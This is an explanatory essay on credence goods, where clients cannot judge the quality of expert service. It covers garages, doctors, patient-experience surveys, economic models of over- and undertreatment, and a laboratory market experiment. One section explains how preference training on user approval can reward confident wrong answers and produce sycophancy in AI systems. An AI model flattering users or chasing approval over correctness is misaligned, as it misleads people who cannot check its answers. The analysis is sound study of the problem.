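# Credence goods and satisfaction scores: what they show about clients judging expert service, human or AI

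## Services whose quality the client cannot check

A credence good is a good or service whose quality, or fit to the buyer's need, the buyer cannot verify even after receiving it. Car repair is the usual example. Suppose a driver's car is losing coolant, and a mechanic tells her it needs a new radiator and fits one. A new gasket, which is a cheap seal, would have stopped the leak just as well. She pays, the car runs without trouble for years, and she gives the garage five stars when it asks for a rating, with no way of finding out that she bought the wrong repair.

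Economists call the mechanic in such a case the expert, the provider who knows more than the client about what the client needs. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, put doctors, lawyers, taxi drivers, computer specialists and financial advisers in the same position. The expert can usually see before the sale what the client needs, but the client often cannot tell even afterwards what kind or quality of service she received. The same is true of teachers and of an AI system that answers a question about a contract or a rash. Hospitals, universities and software companies still routinely collect their clients' opinions, and the answers can affect money, rank or further training. Whether those opinions track quality is an empirical question, which researchers studied in medicine and teaching well before anyone studied it in AI.

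### Search, experience and credence goods

Credence goods belong to a classification based on what a buyer can learn about a good, and when. The economist Phillip Nelson drew up the earlier classes in 1970, and Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, illustrate them with everyday purchases. Petrol is an ordinary good, whose properties everyone knows. Clothes are search goods, which the buyer has to inspect but can inspect before paying. Wine is an experience good, because the buyer learns its quality by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Repair services were among their typical examples.

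Most economists now treat the classes as ranges on a continuum, and one service can have parts of each kind. A driver can compare the garage's posted hourly rate with the rate next door before she commits. She learns by experience whether the staff are civil and whether the puddle under the car has gone. She has to trust the garage on whether the car needed a new cooler. Similarly, a hospital patient knows better than anyone whether the ward was quiet at night and whether the surgeon answered her questions, but she may never know whether she needed the operation.

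How far a service is a credence good also depends on the client. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss study in which the average person's probability of having one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. They take the gap as a sign that the client's ignorance affects what the expert provides. The comparison alone cannot prove this, since doctors' families may differ from other families in health or in their willingness to have surgery. But it fits the idea that an operation is less of a credence good to someone who can question the diagnosis.

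### Undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging

Dulleck and Kerschbamer distinguish three ways an expert can serve a client badly, all of which the leaking car can illustrate. In undertreatment, the repair is too small to solve the problem, as when the cooler has cracked and the mechanic changes only the gasket. Nearly all the money spent is wasted, because the car may run for a few days and then leak again. In overtreatment, the repair is larger than necessary, as it was for the satisfied driver above, who needed a gasket and got a cooler. The larger repair has some extra benefit for her, but less than its extra cost. In overcharging, the mechanic fits the gasket the car needs but bills for a cooler. The repair is right, and the extra money passes from the driver to the mechanic. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer add that overcharging does wider damage over time if drivers who fear it collect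 several opinions, put off repairs or leave the market.

The driver has some chance of noticing only one of these. Afterwards, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer put it, she can observe whether the problem still exists. She has grounds to suspect undertreatment if the leak returns, but otherwise she cannot tell whether the repair was larger than necessary, and she may not even know which repair the mechanic did. An old piece of advice is to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. If the driver finds an old cooler there, she at least knows she wasn't charged for a replacement that never happened. Economists call this condition verifiability, meaning that the client can check which service the expert delivered, though not whether she needed it. To detect overtreatment as well, she would have to be able to tell from the old cooler whether it was sound.

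Even when a problem returns, that is weaker evidence of poor service than it seems. In *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, Emons (1997) describes a wisdom tooth that was in perfect condition at the last check-up but then starts to hurt, so the patient may blame a dentist who did nothing wrong. Unnecessary work can also go unnoticed. In his other examples, brake shoes that a mechanic changed too early work perfectly well, and a patient does perfectly well after losing a healthy appendix.

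A client's satisfaction carries some information about undertreatment, though it also reflects bad luck, and almost none about overtreatment or overcharging. It is even less informative when measured too early, since a driver who rates a repair on the day she collects her car can give five stars to a gasket that fails a few days later.

### What a satisfaction score records

A satisfaction score is a number that summarises clients' own ratings of a service. It can be as simple as an average of star ratings. The most elaborate scores are in American medicine, where the standard surveys are the Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (CAHPS). The hospital version, HCAHPS, goes to patients who have recently left hospital.

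HCAHPS's *Hospital Experience Survey* (2024), the form used for patients who left hospital from January 2025 onwards, has 32 questions. Twenty are about particular things that did or did not happen during the stay. Patients report how often doctors treated them with courtesy and respect, listened carefully and explained things in a way they could understand, choosing between never, sometimes, usually and always. They use the same scale for nurses, the cleanliness of the room and the quiet at night. Those who received a new medicine report whether staff told them what it was for and described possible side effects. Patients give an overall judgment in only two questions, where they rate the hospital from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible) and say whether they would recommend it to friends and family. The other ten are used to skip questions that do not apply, adjust for differences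 between hospitals' patients, or provide data for reports that Congress requires.

The survey for visits to a doctor's practice follows the same plan. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, publishes it in *2025 CAHPS for MIPS Instructions and Survey* (2025). Patients report how often the doctor gave clear explanations, listened well, seemed familiar with their medical history, treated their comments with respect and allowed enough time for the visit. They then rate the doctor from 0 to 10.

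*What Is Patient Experience?*, published by AHRQ, the federal agency for research on healthcare quality, distinguishes patient experience, which these surveys measure, from satisfaction. AHRQ defines satisfaction as whether care met the patient's expectations, and experience as whether something happened, or how often. If two patients each wait forty minutes for help, one who expected an hour is satisfied and one who expected ten minutes is not, though both would report the same wait if they were accurate. Reports of events are also more useful to a hospital that wants to improve. According to HCAHPS (2026), 86 per cent of patients who left American hospitals between July 2024 and June 2025 gave the most favourable answer about doctors' courtesy, but only 49 per cent did so about the explanation of side effects, and a manager can act on the second figure. An overall rating gives a manager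 much less to go on, partly because most patients choose scores near the top of the scale. In AHRQ's *CAHPS Clinician & Group Survey Database 2019 Chartbook* (2019), which covers 330,390 patients of 2,002 practices, 79 per cent rated their provider 9 or 10.

The distinction between experience and satisfaction is sound, but it does not solve the credence problem. A patient can accurately report that the surgeon always explained things clearly, even if she did not need the operation. Neither survey includes questions about whether the diagnosis was right or the treatment necessary, and the designers left these out on purpose. Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2015), who helped develop the surveys, say in *Should Health Care Providers be Accountable for Patients' Care Experiences?* that other sources are better for technical quality and that patients should report on matters for which they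 are the best or only source. On this view, the scores cover the experience part of a hospital stay, and medical records and outcome data cover the credence part. But the general ratings mix the two, because a patient who gives her hospital a 10 is judging the whole stay, including the parts she could not see.

According to HCAHPS, one aim of publishing the survey results is to give hospitals an incentive to improve. Anhang Price and colleagues report that in fiscal year 2014 the hospital survey also made up 30 per cent of the total performance score in Medicare's scheme for paying hospitals by results.

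### Two ways in which the client's ignorance shapes the service

Two different mechanisms can turn the client's ignorance into a worse service, and the same bad repair can come from either.

The credence goods literature is mostly about exploitation, in which an expert knows what the client needs, knows that she can't tell, and provides or bills for something else because he gains by it. The mechanic sells the cooler because he profits from it. Exploitation requires a motive and a gap between what the expert knows and what he tells the client, but it does not require ratings. A taxi driver who takes a stranger the long way from the station will never see her again, so her opinion doesn't matter to him. Economists have therefore looked for remedies in prices and legal rules that remove the gain from cheating, and have used formal models to set out when these should work.

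The other mechanism works through the client's approval. She approves of a service that did not suit her need because she cannot tell that it didn't. Customers or employers then reward the expert for her approval, and his way of working spreads. This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose two honest garages earn the same margin on every repair, so neither gains by selling the larger one, and each sees twenty leaking cars for which a 100-euro gasket is the right repair. The first garage fits twenty gaskets, and one works loose within the week. The garage refits it for free, but the annoyed driver gives one star while the others give five. The average rating is 4.8, and the drivers have paid 2,000 euros in total. The owner of the second garage sincerely distrusts gaskets and fits twenty coolers at 600 euros each. No car comes back, and all twenty drivers give five stars, having paid 12,000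 euros in total. New customers who choose by ratings go to the second garage, and a chain that promotes managers by ratings will promote one who works as its owner does.

Exploitation shifts the service towards whatever profits the expert, while rewarded approval shifts it towards whatever pleases the client, which may be cheap. A doctor who tells an anxious patient that a symptom is nothing to worry about may earn a better rating than one who sends her for an unpleasant test, and if she needed the test, she has been undertreated. The two mechanisms therefore need different remedies. A fixed salary removes the mechanic's profit on coolers, but if it comes with a bonus for good ratings, the mechanic still has a reason to please the client. Both mechanisms can also operate at once, when an expert who knows that the client is mistaken seeks her approval to earn the bonus.

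Critics of patient surveys have long suspected that scores push doctors to grant requests whether or not they are medically justified. Anhang Price and colleagues reply that patients' assessments depend more on how a doctor communicates than on whether they receive the treatment they wanted. A doctor can refuse a request and keep the patient's goodwill by involving her in the decision, proposing an alternative or offering to reconsider if her condition changes. They also knew of no published evidence that providers obtain higher CAHPS scores by giving inappropriate care. The reply has some force, since doctors can win approval without granting every request. But it comes from the surveys' own developers, who themselves recommend watching for unintended effects, and the absence of published evidence in 2015 is only modest reassurance.

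### How users come to judge AI systems

Developers of AI systems collect clients' judgments in several ways and use some of them to change the system. Chat services commonly put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and sometimes they show the user two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Companies also pay people to make many such comparisons, and these raters are often in the client's position, judging answers they could not have written. In preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer typically first fits a second model, the reward model, to the recorded choices. The reward model assigns each answer a number *r* and is fitted so that 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) comes as close as possible to the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B. The developer then adjusts the AI model to produce answers with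 a higher *r*, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the AI model directly on the comparisons. Subscriptions are a less precise signal. Renewals and cancellations change the company's revenue, so managers who watch them have a reason to keep whatever users like, even if renewals never enter the training data.

This procedure rewards correctness only as far as the judges can detect it. Suppose a user asks whether she may deduct an expense from her tax. The true answer is no, but 60 judges out of 100 prefer a warm, confident yes. The formula then scores the wrong answer higher by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41, and training makes answers of that kind more likely. This is a very direct way of rewarding approval, since the approval changes the provider itself. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter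 or validate the user beyond what the facts support, could arise in this way without anyone at the company wanting it. How much the judges can check depends on the task, however. A user who asks for a small computer program can run it to see whether it works, much as the driver can look for a puddle under the car. The same AI system can therefore provide something close to an experience good in one conversation and a credence good in the next.

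## What the economic models of credence goods predict

Early models of credence goods seemed to contradict one another. In some, experts overtreated every client, in others they overcharged a few, and in others they were honest. In 2006, Dulleck and Kerschbamer presented a single model that yields most of these results when one or another of its assumptions fails. Their central finding is that the client's ignorance alone does not explain cheating, because under a short list of conditions, experts who care only about money will choose prices that leave them no reason to cheat.

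### The unifying model

The client in the model knows that she has a problem but not whether it is small or large. She knows only the probability that it is large. The expert finds out by examining her, then chooses between a cheap treatment, which solves only a small problem, and an expensive one, which solves either. She gets the same value from a solved problem whichever treatment solved it, and no value from an unsolved one.

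As with the leaking car, the client has reason to complain only when a large problem gets the cheap treatment. She is equally satisfied with the other three combinations of need and treatment.

In the models, experts post a price for each treatment. Clients see the prices and decide whom to visit, if anyone, and the expert then examines, treats and bills them. Everyone cares only about their own monetary payoff and knows that the others do too. An expert who would earn the same from the right and the wrong treatment provides the right one.

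Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that every client gets the treatment she needs if three conditions hold. First, clients must be alike, with the same chance of a large problem and the same value for a solution. Second, they must be committed to having the treatment once the expert has examined them. This is roughly true of a gearbox repair, where finding the fault is most of the work and nobody wants to pay for it twice. Third, there must be either verifiability, which means that the expert cannot bill for a treatment he did not provide, or liability, which means that he must solve the problem and so cannot undertreat.

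### A worked example

Later researchers have reused the numbers that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) chose for a laboratory version of the model. The client's problem is large with probability 0.5, and solving it is worth 10. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and the expensive one 6. A client who stays away gets 1.6. Prices are whole numbers. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, work out what should happen when four experts compete for four clients and an expert without clients earns nothing. If every client got the right treatment, the average cost would be 4, so each visit would create an average gain of 6 for client and expert to share.

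If there are no rules, the expert earns most by giving everyone the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one. If he bills *p*, the client ends up with 10 − *p* when her problem was small and −*p* when it was large, which averages 5 − *p*. She will come only if that average is at least 1.6, so *p* can be no higher than 3. The expert earns *p* − 2. Competition pushes the price down to 3 but not to 2, where he would earn nothing. The client therefore gets 2 on average and the expert gets 1. Half of the possible gain of 6 is lost because clients with large problems pay and still have the problem.

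Under verifiability the expert must bill for the treatment he provided, and the client can predict which one he will provide by comparing the mark-ups, the price minus his cost, on his price list. If the expensive treatment has the higher mark-up, he will give it to everyone. Competition would bring its price down to 7, leaving the client a gain of 3. If the cheap treatment has the higher mark-up, he will give everyone that one, at a price of 3, and the client's average gain will be 2. With prices of 3 and 7, the mark-up is 1 on both treatments, and the expert provides whichever one she needs. Her problem is always solved, she pays 5 on average, and her average gain is 5. An expert with unequal mark-ups loses his clients to one who posts 3 and 7.

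Under liability the expert must solve the problem but may bill either of his two prices, so he always bills the higher one. Clients expect this and compare experts only on that price. Treatment costs him 4 on average, competition brings the price to 5, and again the client keeps 5 and the expert 1. He has no reason to overtreat, because it would cost him an extra 4 and bring in no extra revenue. He overcharges every client with a small problem, but this does not harm her, because she expected to pay 5 whatever her problem was.

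Competition determines how clients and experts split the gains from trade. In one version of the 2011 design, each client meets a single expert, and both can earn 1.6 by not trading. Without liability or verifiability there is no trade, because the client will pay at most 3, which would leave the expert with 1, less than he earns by not trading. With liability the expert charges 8, and with verifiability he charges 6 or 10 depending on the treatment. Clients still get the right treatment, but on average they keep only 2 and the expert keeps 4.

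### Why equal mark-ups make honesty costless

An honest expert normally gives up the extra profit on the larger job, but at prices of 3 and 7 he loses nothing, because he earns 1 from either treatment. He also benefits from posting such prices. If he listed 3 and 9, a client would expect to get the expensive treatment whatever her problem was. That would leave her with 1, so she would stay at home.

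Dulleck and Kerschbamer see something like equal mark-ups in garages that set standard times for each job and charge one hourly rate, and among insurance brokers and travel agents, who earn similar margins on everything they sell. The garage is a doubtful case, since an hourly rate equalises profit per hour, not per job. A mechanic with an empty afternoon gains by stretching a repair, but one with a full diary doesn't. Dulleck and Kerschbamer make much the same point about taxis. A driver who takes a detour at rush hour loses another fare, but on a quiet evening he loses almost nothing.

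The result also depends on the client knowing what each treatment costs the expert, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer themselves call "obviously a very strong assumption". Few drivers know what a garage pays for a cooler. And because the expert is exactly indifferent between treatments, a small incentive is enough to change his recommendation. A manufacturer's commission of 0.5 on every expensive treatment would give him a reason to recommend it to everyone.

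Equal mark-ups also give the expert no reason to examine the problem carefully. The basic model assumes that he learns what the client needs without effort. If a proper examination took an hour, he could skip it, guess, and earn the same mark-up. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review a 2018 model by Bester and Dahm in which diagnosis takes effort, its result is uncertain, and the client can observe neither the effort nor the result. There, it can help to have one provider diagnose and another treat.

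### What goes wrong when a condition fails

If neither liability nor verifiability holds, undertreatment returns, as in the example without rules. The market can also disappear. If a solution were worth 7 instead of 10, a client who expected the cheap treatment would gain only 1.5, even at a price of 2, which just covers the expert's cost. She would stay home and keep her 1.6, although the right treatment would create a gain of 3.

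When clients differ and the expert has market power, he can sell honest advice to some clients and not to others. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's 2006 survey, clients differ in how likely they are to have a large problem. The expert offers equal mark-ups at fairly high prices, which attract clients whose problem is probably small. He offers the rest the expensive treatment at a bargain price without a real diagnosis, and some of them buy it without needing it. The survey's closest real example is the computer trade, where warehouses sell a few models cheaply while specialist dealers charge more and help the buyer choose. *Too Much or Too Little?* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Konovalov, 2023) also finds that experts provide too much when clients differ mainly in the expected cost of serving them. If clients differ instead in what a solution is worth to them, the 2006 survey finds that experts provide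 too little. Competition between experts removes both problems.

Without commitment, clients can take the diagnosis elsewhere. Under liability alone, the single price of 5 then cannot last, because clients with small problems, who cost the expert 2, subsidise clients with large ones, who cost him 6. A rival can attract the profitable clients by offering to do only small jobs for less than 5. The remaining experts then see only large problems and have to raise their prices. Clients go to the small-job expert first and, if he turns them away, pay for a second examination. With these numbers, this happens if an examination costs the client less than 2. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, following an earlier model by Wolinsky, compare this to backyard garages that do minor repairs and dealers that do everything.

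If experts cannot set their own prices, overcharging can return instead. Experts tell some clients with small problems that the problem is large, and some clients refuse and try someone else. The risk of losing the client limits the lying but does not end it.

Second opinions weaken verifiability less, because competing experts can price each treatment close to its cost, which leaves no profitable clients for a rival to take. But if an expert without competitors charges 6 and 10, a client who learns that she needs the expensive treatment gains nothing by accepting it and will leave if she is free to. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a 2014 model by Fong and colleagues in which the expert must therefore set prices that clients would accept for either treatment. For some combinations of values and probabilities, he then earns most by overtreating or undertreating.

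### Reputation over a known number of visits

Erlei and Meub predict that when no rules keep experts honest, a private reputation will make no difference over 16 rounds with the same clients. A reputation is private if each client can recognise an expert who has let her down but knows nothing about how he treated others. In the last round, the expert has no future business to protect, so he gives the client the cheap treatment and bills her for the expensive one. She expects this whatever he does in round 15, so he cheats in that round too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

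The argument is sure to hold only when a single round has just one equilibrium. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter show that this is the case when each client meets one expert at a time, but not when experts compete and clients can recognise them. In that market, several experts may post the same low price near the end, and a client who expects poor treatment from all of them loses nothing by returning to the one who treated her well earlier. The prospect of her return gives him a reason to treat her well. This allows additional equilibria in which some experts charge 5 for the first nine rounds and clients come because they can expect the right treatment often enough. Good treatment cannot last to the end, because at a price of 5 an expert who undertreats a large problem earns 3 instead of losing 1, and once few rounds remain, later visits are worth less than that difference.

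The unravelling also depends on everyone knowing when the last round is. People rarely know this outside a laboratory; most do not know which visit to their dentist will be the last. The argument is strongest for one-off encounters, where public ratings are supposed to help by letting clients learn from earlier clients' experience.

### Paying the expert by ratings alone

A variation on the example, which does not come from the published models, illustrates what happens when ratings decide the expert's pay. A platform charges each client 5 and passes it on to the expert only if she gives him full marks. She does so whenever her problem seems to have gone when she rates him. He pays for the treatments himself. The table compares three ways he could work, with amounts per client.

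| The expert's practice | Value minus cost of treatment | He earns if failure shows before the rating | He earns if failure shows only afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats each client as needed | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Always gives the expensive treatment | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Always gives the cheap treatment | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |

If clients can see at once that a treatment has failed, the ratings work like a money-back guarantee. An expert who undertreats a large problem saves 4 but loses the 5 that full marks would have earned him, so he treats it properly. If full marks earned him only 3, he would earn more by giving everyone the cheap treatment and accepting bad marks from half of them.

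Ratings do not fall when experts overtreat, however. A client with a small problem gives full marks for either treatment, so an expert who always uses the expensive one has a perfect record while wasting 2 per client. In the table, his own costs discourage this. Even without those costs, he would need some other incentive to prefer overtreatment.

One such push comes from uncertainty combined with reimbursed costs. Suppose the expert is 90 per cent sure that a client's problem is small. The cheap treatment carries a one-in-ten risk of a bad mark, an expected loss to him of 0.5, and the expensive treatment carries none. If he has to pay the extra 4 for the expensive treatment himself, he chooses the cheap one. If an insurer or employer pays for the treatments, he always chooses the expensive one, and 4 is spent to avoid an expected loss to the client of 1. He might do the same even at his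 own expense if a bad mark cost him far more than 5, say by dropping him down a ranking that brings in most of his clients.

The client's beliefs can also lead the expert to overtreat. If she takes a bigger treatment as a sign of more thorough care, and rates it highly enough to bring him an extra 5, the expensive treatment pays for itself whether she needs it or not. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that insured patients may ask for more treatment than they need when it is pleasant, such as a massage, but are much less likely to when it has unpleasant side effects, such as chemotherapy.

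If failure shows only after the rating, the cheap treatment is the most profitable. Every client gives full marks on the day, and the expert earns 3 per client instead of 1. The client's average result falls from 5 to 0, so their combined gain falls by 3. Dulleck and Kerschbamer raise a similar difficulty with liability for repairs. A longer guarantee would catch more of the late failures, but it would also make the expert pay for breakdowns he did not cause and give the owner less reason to take care of the machine. A later rating has part of the same drawback, since a patient may blame her dentist for a new toothache.

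### Measured and unmeasured work

In the models so far, the expert makes only one decision. Most experts divide their time between several tasks, and ratings cover some better than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied this problem for employers in general in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, a worker chooses how much effort to give each task, and his employer sees only noisy measures of the results. The wage is a fixed sum plus an amount for each unit of measured performance. In the main version, the worker's burden depends only on his total effort, so spending more time on one task leaves less for another.

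When a job includes a task that is hard to measure, stronger pay for the measured tasks draws effort away from it. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the best contract can then be a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure part of the work well and the worker would respond strongly to a bonus. The harder a task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for any task that competes with it for attention. They give the example of the argument over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the narrow skills tested. Another example is a factory that pays by the piece and gets more pieces of worse quality.

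For experts, the result implies that a bonus for ratings may worsen the part of the service that clients cannot judge, even if the expert never lies. Suppose a doctor has fifteen minutes per patient and her bonus depends on whether patients say she explained things clearly. She then has a reason to spend two more minutes explaining and two fewer reading the old test results. Her patients would accurately report that her explanations had improved.

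This conclusion depends on the tasks competing. If a doctor who listens carefully also learns what is wrong, paying her to listen will improve the diagnosis too, and a rating that rewards good listening would be useful. Whether the tasks compete or help each other probably differs between services, and the model does not determine which is true. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest avoiding the conflict by putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, with strong incentives only for the first. In a clinic, the person who explains the treatment might earn a bonus for ratings while the person who chooses it gets a salary. The drawback is that the two must then pass information to each other.

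### Undertreatment as a hook

In the 2006 model, a client whose problem persists has a worse outcome and the game ends. In real life, she goes back to the garage or finds another. *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) models these choices. In its model, some experts are always honest and others cheat when it is profitable, and the client cannot tell which kind she has met. She can accept a recommendation or pay to search for another expert. If a treatment fails, she can return to the same expert, which costs less than a new search. Prices are fixed, and the expensive treatment is more profitable.

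Dishonest experts in this model may overtreat some clients and undertreat others. They recommend the expensive treatment for a small problem because it is more profitable. For a large problem, they may recommend the cheap treatment first, because a client is more likely to agree to a small bill. When it fails, she comes back and buys the expensive one. If the profits on the cheap and expensive treatments were 1 and 2, for instance, the expert would earn 3 from her instead of 2, and would also avoid the risk that she refuses the expensive treatment on her first visit. A visible failure can therefore bring the expert more work, whereas the simpler model might suggest that he always loses the client.

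Xu and colleagues also find that, for some parameter values, clients become worse off as the share of honest experts rises. When more experts are honest, clients have more reason to accept recommendations, which makes cheating more profitable for the remaining experts. Better diagnostic skill among experts can also lead to more deliberate undertreatment, while letting experts see a client's earlier diagnoses can reduce it. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe two older models in which the presence of honest or conscientious experts can make the market work less well. In one of them, an opportunist can raise his prices because clients are more willing to believe him. These results depend on particular assumptions, and none of them shows that a more honest profession usually serves its clients worse.

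### Clients who foresee the fraud

Clients in the standard model are ignorant only about their own problem. They know how likely a large problem is, what each treatment costs, and that the expert will cheat whenever it is profitable. When there are no rules, the client who pays 3 expects the cheap treatment and has already allowed for the chance that it will fail. On average she is still better off than if she had stayed at home, and this is always so because she can choose her 1.6 whenever the alternative looks worse. The harm in the model is that some possible gains go to nobody. No client trusts the expert and ends up worse off than she would have been without him, except through bad luck she had allowed for.

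The rating example requires a different kind of client, one who does not know that failures show up after the rating. If she knew, she would expect an average of 0 from paying 5 and would not come. The expert's profit of 3 depends on her mistaking a treatment that seems to work for one that does. She may keep making this mistake if she blames each later failure on bad luck or a new fault. Her payoff can then fall below 1.6, and prices cannot protect her, because she does not infer from them what the expert will do. Equal mark-ups fail in the same way with a client who chooses the lowest price and ignores how the mark-ups differ. Erlei and Meub found that language models behaved roughly like this as clients in the same market, and whether people do better is a question for experiments.

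The standard model also does not account for an expert who is sincerely wrong. The garage owner who distrusts gaskets would keep fitting coolers even if mark-ups were equal, and under liability he would do so at his own expense. In either case, price competition would put pressure on him if clients noticed that he charged more and did not attribute the difference to his record of trouble-free repairs.

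## Laboratory markets and undercover visits to human sellers

The economic models assume that experts care only about money and that clients foresee what experts will do. Both assumptions are hard to check in an ordinary garage or clinic because an outsider does not know what the client needed. Economists get around this by running laboratory markets, in which a computer assigns each client a problem. They also use undercover visits, or audits, in which they send working experts a client whose needs they already know, such as a patient with healthy teeth.

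### A laboratory market with 936 participants

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter recruited 936 undergraduates to play the market from the worked example, in which a treatment costs the expert 2 or 6, a solution is worth 10 and anyone who stays out gets 1.6. Each group had four experts and four clients, who kept their roles for 16 rounds. After each round, a client learned only her own payoff, from which she could work out what she had paid and whether her problem had been solved. Participants kept their winnings, about 14 euros each.

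The researchers switched four features on and off, producing 16 versions of the market. The features were liability, verifiability, private reputation and competition. With private reputation, a client could recognise an expert she had met before. With competition, she saw the price lists of all four experts and chose among them; otherwise, the computer paired her with one at random.

The table gives the results in per cent. Trade is the share of clients who visited an expert. The gain achieved is what clients and experts together earned beyond their payoffs from staying out, as a share of the most they could have earned. The undertreatment rate covers visitors with large problems, and the overtreatment rate covers those with small ones. The overcharging rate covers clients who needed and got the cheap treatment from an expert whose prices for the two treatments differed. A dash marks a kind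 of cheating that the rules made impossible.

| Rule | Market | Trade | Gain achieved | Under-treatment | Over-treatment | Over-charging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Single expert | 45 | 18 | 53 | 6 | 88 |
| None | Reputation | 63 | 27 | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| None | Competition | 73 | 13 | 73 | 8 | 79 |
| None | Competition and reputation | 85 | 14 | 64 | 10 | 62 |
| Verifiability | Single expert | 50 | 16 | 60 | 5 | – |
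| Verifiability | Reputation | 60 | 30 | 38 | 12 | – |
| Verifiability | Competition | 88 | 34 | 53 | 13 | – |
| Verifiability | Competition and reputation | 93 | 46 | 36 | 19 | – |
| Liability | Single expert | 82 | 84 | – | 3 | 75 |
| Liability | Reputation | 76 | 72 | – | 8 | 70 |
| Liability | Competition | 99 | 92 | – | 6 | 70 |
| Liability | Competition and reputation | 98 | 96 | – | 13 | 66 |
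| Both | Single expert | 82 | 81 | – | 3 | – |
| Both | Reputation | 76 | 71 | – | 7 | – |
| Both | Competition | 98 | 88 | – | 12 | – |
| Both | Competition and reputation | 99 | 93 | – | 9 | – |

Liability worked much as the theory predicted. With a single expert, it raised trade from 45 to 82 per cent and the share of the possible gain achieved from 18 to 84 per cent. In more than 80 per cent of visits the higher listed price was 8, the predicted figure. Clients paid an average of 7.77, up from 7.08 without rules, but they earned 2.12 instead of 1.00. Experts overcharged most clients with small problems, but this cost the clients little because the two prices on a typical list were close together.

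Competition lowered prices by about 2 and brought more clients into the market under every set of rules. Without liability or verifiability, the extra visits did little good. Experts gave the cheap treatment to 73 per cent of clients with large problems, and the market achieved 13 per cent of the possible gain. Under liability, competition reduced experts' earnings to about 1.2 on average, less than they would have earned by staying out.

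### Where the theory failed

The theory failed most on verifiability. It predicts that verifiability works as well as liability, but when clients in the laboratory met a single expert, verifiability made no significant difference to trade or to the gain achieved. The equal mark-ups that should have kept experts honest appeared on only about 4 per cent of price lists. The most popular list charged 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. The expert earns 4 on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one, so once the client has come, he gains by undertreating her. The list still looks fair, because expert and client each earn 3 on average if he treats and bills her honestly.

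Equal mark-ups did not guarantee honesty either. Experts who posted them overtreated 40 per cent of clients with small problems, against 5 per cent under verifiability as a whole. The 40 per cent figure rests on very few cases, because only 4 per cent of about 700 price lists, fewer than 30, had equal mark-ups. Still, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter have a plausible explanation. At prices of 4 and 8, the expert earns 2 whichever treatment he provides. A client with a small problem ends up with 6 after the cheap treatment and 2 after the expensive one. An expert who dislikes earning less than his client can therefore reduce her earnings to his own level without losing money. In a companion experiment with fixed prices, only a minority of experts behaved as though they cared solely about their own money. Such feelings matter less under liability, because the client pays the higher price anyway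 and an unnecessary expensive treatment does her no harm.

Because of this result, the researchers dropped the old advice to ask the mechanic for the replaced part, which two of them had endorsed in 2006.

In the market without rules, the theory predicted no trade with a single expert, yet 45 per cent of clients traded, and 27 per cent of the experts gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds. At that rate of trade an expert saw about seven clients, of whom three or four had large problems, so a perfect record was not especially hard to keep. Other laboratory work also suggests that some experts have motives besides money. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an experiment in which experts who had made clients a non-binding promise cheated them less.

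Despite this partial honesty, when there was no liability, clients who met a single expert earned about 1.0 on average, less than the 1.6 they would have earned by never visiting. In theory, clients would have foreseen the cheating, but these clients learned about it slowly and only from failures. When an expert had solved their problem, 57 per cent visited an expert in the next round, compared with 32 per cent when he had undertreated them. The decision to visit again is the closest thing in this experiment to a satisfaction score, and it responded to undertreatment, the only kind of cheating that clients could notice for certain.

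When there were no rules, reputation raised trade from 45 to 63 per cent and lowered overcharging from 88 to 62 per cent. But undertreatment stayed at 56 per cent, and the experts rather than the clients earned more. The researchers suspect that being able to recognise an expert made clients too trusting. Reputation had a large effect in earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran. Their market is the same except that every problem is large, which makes it a market for an experience good, where a client always notices when the expert cheats her. The contrast suggests that reputation has much less effect once some cheating can go unnoticed.

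Under verifiability, competition and reputation together lowered undertreatment from 60 to 36 per cent and raised overtreatment from 5 to 19 per cent. An expert who wants clients to return has reason to avoid visible failures, and the expensive treatment never fails. This may explain some of the rise in overtreatment, but not all of it, because competition without reputation also raised overtreatment, to 13 per cent.

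### Uncertain diagnosis and insurance

Overtreatment, at 19 per cent, was a smaller problem in this market than it seems to be in medicine. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter suggest three reasons. Doctors often cannot set their own prices, and official prices may favour the bigger treatment. Diagnosis is uncertain, and doctors may do more to be safe because patients can sue them. Insurers also pay most of the bills.

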